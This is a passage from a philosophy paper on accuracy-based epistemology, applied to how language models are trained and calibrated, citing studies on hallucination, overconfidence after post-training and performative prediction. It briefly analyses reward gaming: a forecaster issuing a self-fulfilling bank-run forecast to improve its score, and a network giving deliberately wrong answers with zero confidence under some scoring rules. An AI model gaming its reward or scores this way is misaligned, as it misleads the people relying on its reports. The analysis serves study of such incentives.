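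In some cases, no credence is rational on their account. They describe a version of Promotion in which Alice is certain to be promoted if her credence is below 0.5 and certain not to be if it is 0.5 or higher. Whatever her credence is, she ought to prefer the opposite extreme. They accept this result and compare her to Betsy, who has to press one of two buttons that pay her money. Sensors detect which button she prefers and make that one pay 50 dollars and the other 100. If she has no preference, one button pays 10 dollars and the other pays nothing. Betsy can't have preferences that fit the payments, and they attribute this to the world rather than to a fault in their account of rationality.

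Thwarted Accuracy is another such case. Someone with credences of 0.8 in X and 0.1 in its negation knows that X is true, so she ought to prefer credences of 1 and 0. But if she had those, X would be false and she ought to prefer 0 and 1, and if she had those, X would be true. The same happens with every other pair. On this account, the incoherent credences are therefore irrational, but so is every coherent alternative, so their irrationality hardly counts against incoherence in particular. Konek and Levinstein could add that 0.8 and 0.1 have a further fault, since 0.85 and 0.15 dominate them in the nonconsequentialist sense. They would then have to explain why a person should care about that fault when no available credences are rational and 0.8 and 0.1 are by far the most accurate.

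### Following evidence, and explaining it by accuracy

Carr thinks the rules that ignore the effects of having a credence make sense only as rules about mathematical objects, not about anyone's state of mind. She leaves open why we should care how close a mathematical object is to the truth. Kevin Dorst's two-level theory offers a way to make sense of these rules. On his theory, people should simply conform to their evidence, and accuracy explains why evidential support has the structure it does. The mathematical object is then the function that specifies how strongly a body of evidence supports each proposition. Nobody adopts that function, so there is nothing odd about assessing it in worlds where nobody has credences that match it.

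This explains well what is wrong with credences of 0.8 and 0.1 in Thwarted Accuracy. The mind-reader rewards people for having them, but he doesn't change how much any evidence supports X. Evidence that supported X to degree 0.8 and not-X to degree 0.1 would be a worse guide to the truth than evidence that supported them to degrees 0.85 and 0.15, whether or not X was true. Evidence therefore can't support X and not-X to degrees 0.8 and 0.1, so someone who conforms to her evidence won't have those credences.

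It is less clear which credences she should have instead. Dorst suggests that accuracy may also explain a principle of indifference, which says that evidence favouring neither of two possibilities supports them equally. If so, the teacher's information in Handstand supports success to degree 0.5. But people usually know something about their own states of mind, and this knowledge may be part of their evidence. If it is, the evidence of someone who knows she is certain of success supports certainty, and the evidence of someone who knows her credence is 0.2 supports 0.2. Every credence then conforms to the evidence of the person who has it, as on Konek and Levinstein's account. In the version of Promotion where Alice's chance is always 0 or 1, however, no credence conforms to her evidence.

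Dorst could exclude a person's knowledge of her current credences from the evidence that determines what they should be. That would give stable answers, but it would ignore something relevant that she knows. If Alice knows that her credence is 0.3 and that her promotion is therefore certain, it seems wrong to say that her evidence leaves open whether she will be promoted. The two-level theory doesn't settle which facts count as evidence, so it can't resolve these cases by itself.

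Self-referential sentences, like the liar paradox's "This sentence is false," pose a different problem, because Dorst's doubt that anyone could construct a bribe on his theory doesn't extend to them. Consider "Alice's evidence supports this sentence to a degree below 0.5." If her evidence supports it to degree 0.5, it is false, and the most accurate support function would give its negation a value of 1. The argument that evidential support must be probabilistic then fails for the same reason that Caie's example poses a problem for credences. Such sentences are rare, and a defender could reasonably hope that a general solution to the liar paradox will cover them.

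Dorst admits that his theory doesn't explain why people should conform to their evidence, and that omission is harder to overlook in Handstand. A person in that case who keeps her credence at 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25 and knows how she could reduce it to 0. Dorst can say that certainty would go beyond what the teacher told her. But to explain why that should matter more than being right, he has to appeal to something other than accuracy.

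## What training against an inaccuracy measure rewards

Developers train language models with the log score, which philosophers also use to argue about what people should believe. A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes text as input and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next.

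In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts each next token in existing text and receives a log penalty based on the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. An algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

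Suppose the token "rain" follows a certain phrase 70 per cent of the time, and treat all other tokens as a single alternative. Under the log score, a network that gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, and one that gives it 0.9 averages 0.76. Because the log score is strictly proper, any probability other than the frequency has a higher average penalty. A person with credence 0.7 in rain would expect the same penalties, but her expectation is based on her own opinion rather than on a frequency in the text.

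When "rain" comes next, the algorithm pushes its probability p up with a force proportional to 1 − p. When something else comes next, it pushes p down with a force proportional to p. If "rain" comes next 70% of the time and p is 0.9, the upward pushes average 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the downward pushes average 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so p falls. At p = 0.7, both average 0.21 and cancel out.

### Text that is already written

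The network's outputs during pretraining don't change the text. Its context also comes from the text rather than from its own earlier predictions, so a strange prediction at one point can't make later tokens easier to predict. Emily could improve her accuracy about ten children by denying that she saw an eleventh, but the network can't lower its penalty in a similar way. As the weights change, the penalty measures how well each successive state of the network fits a fixed world. Carr's classic formula makes the same comparison, with a person's current credences in place of the frequencies.

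*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts, and that McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956.

Pretraining rewards accuracy about the text, which can differ from accuracy about the text's subject. If 70 per cent of the passages that contain a certain sentence complete it with a popular misconception, the network with the lowest average penalty gives that completion a probability of 0.7.

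*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network trained on error-free text can still produce false statements. Suppose a network has to state the birthday of someone whose birthday did not appear in its training text. Its best policy is to spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives it a penalty of about 5.9. But a date drawn at random from those probabilities will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of facts appearing exactly once in the training text sets an approximate lower limit on the rate of such errors. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained network should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of how likely the next fact is to be one that the training text never mentioned.

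A network that answered every question with "I don't know" would avoid these errors but predict the text very badly. A low penalty therefore doesn't mean the sentences a network produces are mostly true.

### One probability for two contexts

A person can usually change her credence about the weather without changing her credence about a film. A network's probabilities are harder to change separately because the same weights produce them all. When the network can't distinguish two contexts, it gives a token the same probability in both.

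If the token follows 90 per cent of the time in one context and 50 per cent of the time in another, and the first context is three times as common, the token's overall frequency is (3 × 0.9 + 0.5)/4 = 0.8. A model that uses the same probability in both contexts gets the lowest average log penalty by using 0.8.

| Probability given | Penalty in the common context | Penalty in the rare context | Overall average |
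|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in both | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 in both | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 in both | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 separately | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

A network that starts at 0.5 is exactly right about the rare context. Training moves it to 0.8, which is wrong in both contexts, because the gain in the common one outweighs the loss in the rare one. Berker objected to this sort of exchange between propositions, but here it doesn't depend on any influence over the world. Ranking states instead of acts doesn't avoid the exchange, since 0.8 is the best state the network can be in. Separate probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 would rank higher still, and a network able to distinguish the contexts could reach them.

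Kalai and colleagues give a real example of the same limitation. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. The openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so such a model must give "her mind" the same probability after both. If the two openings are equally common, the model will get the pronoun wrong at least half the time.

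The one virtue of the shared probability of 0.8 is that it is calibrated, since the token follows 80 per cent of the time when the network gives it 0.8. The example supports Joyce's complaint that one can be well calibrated while knowing rather little.

Training against a strictly proper measure doesn't always produce calibration. Strict propriety guarantees that the true frequencies have the lowest penalty, but a network may be unable to represent them. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) replaces that guarantee with a weaker condition. It considers adjustments that depend only on a network's output, such as "whenever it gives 0.8, use 0.75 instead". A network is close to calibrated if and only if no reasonably smooth adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty much. The network with two contexts meets the condition, because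 replacing 0.8 with any other number would raise its average penalty. Replacing it with 0.9 in the common context alone would lower the penalty, but an adjustment that depends only on the output has to apply in both contexts.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to explain why networks that have only been through pretraining are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers when they answer in a word or a sentence. This is more surprising because pretraining scores only the separate tokens, and a network might answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues drew many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and treated the share in the largest group as the network's confidence. They found this calibration across models with between 0.5 billion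 and 70 billion weights.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration by arguing that pretraining should make any easy reduction in the penalty. If a network were 70 per cent confident on a set of questions and right on 60 per cent of them, it could reduce its penalty by making its top answers slightly less probable. To do so, it needs some indication of which answer it will give before it starts responding. This suggests that calibration should fail when the network reasons at length before answering, since the answer may depend on reasoning it has yet to produce. The experiments agreed with that prediction, but the theory is partly conjectural because they have fully proved only one of its three steps.

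### Predictions that influence their outcomes

Outside pretraining, a prediction can change what it predicts. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two standards for such cases. A prediction is performatively stable if, on the outcomes that result from making it, no other prediction would have a lower expected penalty. It is performatively optimal if no other prediction would have a lower expected penalty when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself produce.

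One of their examples involves a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The chance of heads is 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 0.5. A prediction of about 0.722 is stable because it produces a chance of 0.722. A prediction of 0.75 produces a chance of 0.725, but its expected Brier penalty is 0.2000, compared with 0.2006 for the stable prediction. The penalty is lower because the higher prediction makes the coin easier to predict, which outweighs the slight error about the chance.

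| Case | Chance after a prediction of p | Stable predictions | Optimal predictions (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text already written | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Biased coin | 0.7 + 0.1(p − 0.5) | 0.722 | 0.75 |
| Promotion | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leap | p | every p from 0 to 1 | 0 and 1 |

Leap shows how much depends on the method of training. Imagine that a network predicts whether Bob will clear the chasm, and that his chance of success equals whatever probability y it announces. Developers could record the results of many jumps and then fit the network to them as if they were text. If y is 0.6, about 60 per cent of the recorded jumps succeed. On those jumps, a probability of x has an average Brier penalty of 0.24 + (x − 0.6)², so the best fit is 0.6 and y stays where it is. The same is true of every other starting value. (With only a few jumps at a time, luck will move y about, but no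 value attracts it on average.)

Alternatively, developers could adjust the network to reduce its total expected penalty, y(1 − y). The slope of this expression is 1 − 2y, so reducing the penalty raises y if it is above 0.5 and lowers it if it is below, until it reaches 1 or 0. The inaccuracy measure and the jumper are the same as before. The only difference is that the training algorithm now accounts for the effect of y on the jump.

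Fitting a network to recorded outcomes doesn't always converge. In Promotion, a network that announces 0.7 produces a chance of 0.3. If developers refit it completely, it announces 0.3, which produces a chance of 0.7, and the cycle repeats forever. Alice went back and forth in the same way under Konek and Levinstein's comparison of credal states. If the developers instead move the prediction only a small part of the way each time, it approaches 0.5.

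Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, apply these ideas to AI systems that forecast events. They count a forecast as honest if it matches the forecaster's own beliefs once the forecast is out, and under a strictly proper measure the honest forecasts are exactly the stable ones. Training on the score of each recorded outcome leads towards stable forecasts, if it converges at all. Policy-gradient methods, a common type of reinforcement learning, lead towards optimal ones. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out different outputs and an algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more probable, whether a forecast was rewarded for changing the world or for being well informed. Developers could also select for optimal forecasts by accident if they tried many training methods and kept the one with the best total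 score.

An example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows why the difference between honest and optimal forecasts could matter. A newspaper publishes a forecast of whether a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money, and the customers read it. With the formula used in the example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all honest, because each matches the chance of a run once customers have read it. But the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 1, which makes the chance of a run about 0.95. Its expected penalty is 0.05, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.1. A forecaster that cared only about its score would therefore predict that a run is certain, even though publishing that forecast makes a run very likely.

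Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule eliminates the problem, since for every such rule there are cases where the only honest forecast is not optimal. When there are just two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, some rules keep the gap between the optimal forecast and the probabilities it produces as small as one likes, but only by penalizing mistakes vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the gap averaged 0.10.

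Oesterheld and colleagues point out that performative optimality corresponds to the evidential version of Greaves's epistemic decision theory, which treats adopting a credence as evidence about the facts. Stability corresponds to what Greaves calls the deliberational causal version, in which a person keeps revising her credences until they are the best ones given the facts she then expects. One could also compare stability with Konek and Levinstein's view, though this is an interpretation and not an established result. They held that any credence is rational in Leap and only 0.5 is rational in Promotion, and these are the stable predictions.

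The comparison also helps explain why they found no rational credence in the version of Promotion where Alice's chance jumps from 1 to 0 once her credence reaches 0.5. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a theorem of Brouwer's in 1954 to show that a public prediction can come true even when people react to it. The theorem requires the chance to vary with the prediction without sudden jumps, a condition that Alice's case doesn't meet.

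Language models can also influence the text that later models are pretrained on, because people publish model-written text and some of it can end up in the training data. But each round of pretraining fits a network to a fixed set of text, so the process resembles repeated refitting to recorded outcomes. It doesn't reward the network for making future text easier to predict.

### Rewarding correct answers

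After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions and solves problems. One common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The network writes an answer to a question, a program checks it, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Unlike next-token training, this method scores text the network itself wrote.

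Suppose a network can't tell a group of questions apart, and that answer A is right for 70 per cent of them and answer B for the rest. If it gives A with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). That is 0.58 when p is 0.7, 0.66 when p is 0.9 and 0.70 when p is 1. So its expected reward is highest when it gives A every time.

This expected reward equals 1 minus the expected plain distance, the measure that would lead someone who thinks rain 70 per cent likely to become certain of it. This is fine for choosing an answer, since someone who has to guess should always guess the more probable one. It is a problem when people treat the probability of an answer as a sign of how likely it is to be right, because after enough training of this kind that probability may be close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

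Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a general version of the point. Unless developers add a term that rewards variety, a model can maximise expected correctness by putting all its probability on one correct response to each question. They also measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. During training on mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy wherever confidence is higher, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on a set of competition problems.

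Kalai and colleagues trace some of the pressure to guess to the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

They suggest that tests should announce a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0 and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer would lose 9 points, so answering would raise a model's expected score only if it was more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Multiplying every score by 1 − t turns this into the kind of decision from which Schervish built proper scoring rules. A set of these tests would therefore amount to a Brier score if the thresholds were spread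 evenly from 0 to 1 and suitably weighted.

### Adding a Brier penalty to the reward

A more direct remedy is to make the network state its confidence and then score that as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason about a question, give an answer and then write down a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

1 − (q − 1)² if the answer was correct, and

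−q² if it was wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² increases with p, the expected reward is highest for giving the answer most likely to be correct and honestly stating how likely it is.

The first term, for correctness, is essential. A network scored on its Brier penalty alone could give an answer that was certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0 and receive a perfect score. This resembles an epistemic bribe, because the network chooses the proposition its confidence is about and can gain accuracy by choosing one that is sure to be false.

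The choice of inaccuracy measure matters here in a way it doesn't in pretraining. If the penalty is the log score, the expected reward for an honest answer is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so it would be the better choice on questions below that threshold. Damani and colleagues prove that suitably weighted proper measures avoid this problem if they are bounded, meaning that the penalty can only get so large.

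The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They compared this model with one given ordinary training for correctness, and also tested both on six sets of other kinds of questions. In the table, the Brier penalty is an average per question. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after grouping answers by confidence.

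| Model | Accuracy | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the middle row is wrong 37 per cent of the time, and its Brier penalty and calibration error are both 0.37, as one would expect if it always claimed to be certain. It was better calibrated than the original model on the training task, but only because it got more answers right. On other kinds of question, where its accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse.

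Damani and colleagues also checked whether the stated confidences were coherent. They collected the different answers a model gave to the same question, at most one of which could be right, and added up its average confidence in each. For the model trained with the Brier reward, the totals were close to 1 on the training task but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar tasks, as they do for the person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The totals for the model trained on correctness alone were further from 1. So rewarding accuracy brought the confidences closer to satisfying the probability axioms, but didn't make them satisfy the axioms in general.

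Ma and colleagues dispute the claim that the extra term does not reduce accuracy. When they applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, calibration improved, but the model solved noticeably fewer problems than one rewarded for correctness alone. They argue that in an overconfident model, weight changes that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence, so the two parts of the reward conflict. Their own method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. It matched the accuracy of ordinary training and reduced average calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

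The two results are compatible. Damani and colleagues' theorem concerns which output gets the highest reward, while Ma and colleagues' argument concerns how training reaches that output. Even when the right output gets the highest reward, training can have difficulty reaching it.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Researchers have long suspected that post-training damages calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 graphs for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and clearly worse calibration after reinforcement learning. In several 2026 studies, researchers measure the change in more recent models and try to separate its causes.

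Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They read confidence directly from the probabilities the models gave the four options. Post-training raised the average share of correct answers from 68 to 72 per cent, but average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 and the average Brier penalty from 0.15 to 0.22. The post-trained models' probabilities were therefore further from the truth overall. Formatting the questions as a conversation made calibration slightly worse still.

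The same researchers found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question and an answer, either as its own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how they asked. The proposition was the same in both cases, so the evidence about the question can't explain the difference.

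The effect is larger for obscure facts. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of pretrained and post-trained models. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which a model gave an average probability per token of at least 0.95. Post-training made these errors 10 to 35 times as common. In Qwen3-8B they rose from 50 to 1,768. Calibration error also rose, from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points. When the researchers gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the pretrained ones, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common, so the conversational format accounts for only part of the increase.

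Huang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to a form of post-training that uses pairs of answers in which people or another model have marked one as better. The standard method rewards a network for making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Widening that gap always increases the reward a little, even when the network has no knowledge to support it, whereas the log score in pretraining stops rewarding a higher probability once it matches the frequency in the text. When Huang and colleagues limited the gap, one model made up to 35 per cent fewer confident errors than with the standard method.

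Reinforcement learning can also reduce calibration error. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training for correctness did so on several sets of mathematics problems. On one of them, accuracy rose from 61 to 70 per cent and calibration error fell from 34 to 26 percentage points. A model that always claimed 95 per cent confidence would show almost the same improvement, from 34 to 25. As in Damani and colleagues' experiment, a lower calibration error may only mean that accuracy has risen towards a level of confidence that was too high throughout.

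Post-training can also change a network's output probabilities without removing the information they used to carry. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told models to choose between options with stated probabilities, then measured how far their choices departed from those probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released every stage of its training, the distance was 0.24 after pretraining. It rose to 0.32 after training on example conversations, 0.41 after training on pairs of answers and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. For another model, Qwen2.5, extra pretraining on computer code slightly lowered the distance, from 0.20 to 0.17, whereas post-training raised it to 0.54.

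In the simplest case, the researchers told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 trials. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B.

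## Which reading could apply to network outputs

GPT-4o's choices didn't match its own description of the distribution, so a network can produce more than one number for the same question. One has to say which of these numbers, if any, might be credences before asking whether they aim at accuracy.

The main candidates for a network's credences are the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, the confidence expressed in the text it generates, and internal states that differ between true and false claims. These states are patterns of activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while processing text.

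Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when researchers call a model confident or unsure, they usually mean it literally. For example, researchers who want honest systems worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has confidence of its own, which the imitation could misrepresent. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive and doubt that the usual ways of measuring credences work.

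### Text and the world

Suppose that 80 per cent of the passages beginning "The only human-made structure visible from the Moon is" continue with "the Great Wall of China". This popular claim is false, since no human-made structure is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. The table shows two ways of scoring the phrase's probability, treating the whole phrase as a single token.

| Probability of "the Great Wall" | Average log penalty on the text | Brier penalty as a credence that the wall is visible |
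|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.86 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Pretraining pushes the probability towards 0.8, which is the best prediction of the text but the worst of these three opinions about the wall. The probability also depends on the kind of text. If the phrase follows 90 per cent of the time in lists of trivia and 5 per cent in astronomy textbooks, a network that can tell them apart should give it 0.9 in the lists and 0.05 in the textbooks. Both numbers are right as predictions of what each kind of writer will say, though they would contradict each other as credences about the wall.

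One could reply that token probabilities are credences about text. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly says that any beliefs that models might have would concern statistical correlations between tokens. The reply suits pretraining, where each prediction concerns a passage that someone has already written, but it suits a network writing its own text less well. If a program picks each token at random according to the network's probabilities, a token with probability 0.8 has a 0.8 chance of appearing next because the network gave it that probability. The network's probabilities then could not be mistaken estimates of the chances, just as Bob's credence in Leap always equalled his chance of clearing the chasm.

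### Ranking outputs by accuracy

A meteorologist can fit a simple regression formula that turns humidity and air pressure into a probability of rain. If the formula gives 0.7 and it rains, the Brier penalty is 0.09, just as it would be for a person. The evaluative reading therefore applies to the formula's outputs, and to a network's outputs in the same way. But we wouldn't ordinarily say that the formula has credences about the weather, so being able to rank a network's outputs by accuracy doesn't show that they are credences.

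Even a ranking requires a proposition for each number. The regression's output has one, because the meteorologist decided that it would stand for the probability of rain. Token probabilities have no propositions already assigned to them, and Keeling and Street show how hard it is to supply them.

In their example, the question is whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. Suppose a network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, other affirmative answers such as "absolutely" 0.10, negative answers 0.15, "probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.13. Taking the probability of "Yes" alone as the network's credence gives 0.50. Adding the other affirmative answers raises it to 0.60. Dividing that by the total for affirmative and negative answers, 0.75, raises it to 0.80. Since Fincher did direct the film, the Brier penalties for these three credences are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04.

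Keeling and Street reject all three methods. Even the last method leaves out "probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim just as "Yes" does. It is unclear how to combine a 12 per cent probability of "probably" with a 60 per cent probability of a plain affirmative. The probabilities can also change when someone rephrases the question without changing its meaning.

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) defend a version of the last method. They exclude phrases such as "I am quite sure" because whether a model's hedges fit its credences is a separate question, and one couldn't answer it using a measure that already included the hedges. This is a sensible reason to exclude them, but it doesn't help with rephrased questions.

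Temperature causes another difficulty. It is a number by which the user can divide all of a network's scores before they become probabilities. If two options have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to about 0.84, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.60. Keeling and Street suggest that 1 is the natural choice because developers normally use it in training. But a quite different temperature may make a network's probabilities most useful as estimates about the world. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to factual questions best matched its share of correct answers at a temperature of 4.1. With two options, that temperature turns 0.99 into about 0.75.

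Someone who only wants to rank outputs can choose whichever method and temperature give the lowest penalty, as the meteorologist might adjust her formula. This isn't a reliable way to find out how confident the network is, because the most accurate number may differ from the network's own confidence.

The method also determines whether the credences can violate probabilism. Token probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, so credences about the next token could never be incoherent in the way that 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is. Hofweber and colleagues' formula can produce that pair because it calculates a credence for each proposition separately. They regard such a result as a possible failure of rationality, not as a reason to deny that the numbers are credences.

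### Designers, selection and goals

The teleological reading applies only if something gives the outputs a purpose. That could be the intentions of the people who built the network, the training process that shaped it, or a goal that the network itself represents.

Designers' intentions are the easiest to establish, but they explain the least. The meteorologist built the regression to forecast rain, which gives it a purpose but doesn't give it credences. Relying on designers' intentions also leads to odd distinctions. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a network's internal states could count as beliefs if its developers deliberately trained it on true text, but not if the text merely happened to be true. Suppose two teams train identical networks on the same true text, but only one team chose the text because it was true. Every adjustment to the weights and every later answer would be the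 same, yet on this view only that team's network could have beliefs.

Selected functions, the kind Millikan attributes to hearts, don't depend on anyone's intentions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training can give networks such functions, because it keeps arrangements of weights that lower the penalty much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals reproduce. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and training adjustments are not. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) reaches a related view by drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who includes learning from feedback among the processes that can determine what counts as success for a system.

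In pretraining, token probabilities succeed when they match the text. Hofweber and colleagues think the same standard applies to everything inside a pretrained network. The network might build an internal model of the world to help it predict text, but if a false and simpler model predicted the text better, that model would meet the standard. They conclude that a pretrained network has no beliefs, even if it represents the world.

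This argument moves too quickly from the whole network to its parts. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but the heart's function is to pump blood, which is how it helps them reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, similarly object to inferring how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Humans evolved under selection for reproduction, yet they track the truth about many things. An internal state of a network could have the function of tracking truth if that is how it helped the network predict text.

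*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies how such a state can arise. In its simplest setup, each training sequence names two subjects and gives an attribute for each. Both attributes are correct in 80 per cent of sequences and random in the rest. With 20 possible attributes, a network that ignores whether the first attribute is correct should give the correct second attribute a probability of 0.81. A network that distinguishes correct first attributes from incorrect ones should give it 0.99 after a correct one and 0.05 after an incorrect one, which lowers the average log penalty on the second attribute from about 1.05 to 0.65. In experiments, training a very small network produced a "truth direction", a combination of activations that separates true statements from false ones.

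The truth direction helps the network predict text because writers who have said one true thing are likely to say another. After a false statement, this direction makes the network less likely to continue with the truth. So an internal state can have the function of tracking truth while the output has the function of matching the text, true or not. But the toy experiment doesn't show what large networks track. For sentences about the Great Wall, a state that tracked what most writers accept would predict the text better than one that tracked the facts.

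Functions of this kind may also require something that uses the state. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that theories like Millikan's assume an organised system whose states guide later behaviour, and then explain what those states are about. In a network, later layers compute with earlier layers' activations, so there is at least something that could use an internal truth state.

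It is less clear that anything uses a token probability as an estimate. Pretraining uses the probability to calculate the penalty. When the network writes, the probability usually sets the chance that the token is picked next. A person who used a credence of 0.7 in rain this way would take her umbrella on 70 per cent of such mornings, chosen at random. She would make the wrong choice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent if she always took it. Someone who treats 0.7 as an estimate considers it together with how much she minds getting wet and carrying an umbrella. If credences are for using, as Joyce says, a token probability may become something like a credence only when a person or another part of the system uses it as an estimate.

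Later training can also change what an output is for. Penguins' flippers descend from wings, but a flipper isn't defective because a penguin can't fly with it. Rewarding a network for correct answers pushes the probability of the more likely answer towards 1. If the network then gives 0.99 to answers that are right 70 per cent of the time, it is a poor estimator, but its probabilities may be doing what the later training selected them to do. Its internal states might keep their old function, provided the network still needs them to find the answer.

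Among network outputs, stated confidence is the strongest candidate for having accuracy about the world as a selected function. When developers apply a Brier penalty to the confidence a network writes down, training favours confidence that is close to the truth about whether the answer is correct, but only to the extent that the grading is accurate. Hofweber and colleagues concede that people who rate answers for truthfulness reward what they believe to be true. If most raters believed that the Great Wall was visible from the Moon, training would favour confidence that it is.

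Whether a network itself represents accuracy as a goal is a separate question. In 2024 Goldstein and Levinstein considered it an open question whether language models' dispositions to act were stable enough for the models to count as having goals of any kind. They found the most suggestive evidence in the models' behaviour in games. But even a network that plainly pursued a goal, such as winning a game, need not also have accuracy as a goal. A chess player wants accurate opinions about the board mainly because they help her win. Showing that a network had accuracy itself as a goal would require evidence that it gave up other things for accuracy, or that it accepted epistemic bribes like the one offered to Emily.

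### When a penalty becomes a norm

The penalty in training changes the network's weights, but this alone doesn't make a high-penalty output a mistake, just as a river's smoothing of stones doesn't make a rough stone incorrect. The constitutive reading requires that the output be subject to a norm, so its defender has to explain what makes the penalty a norm.

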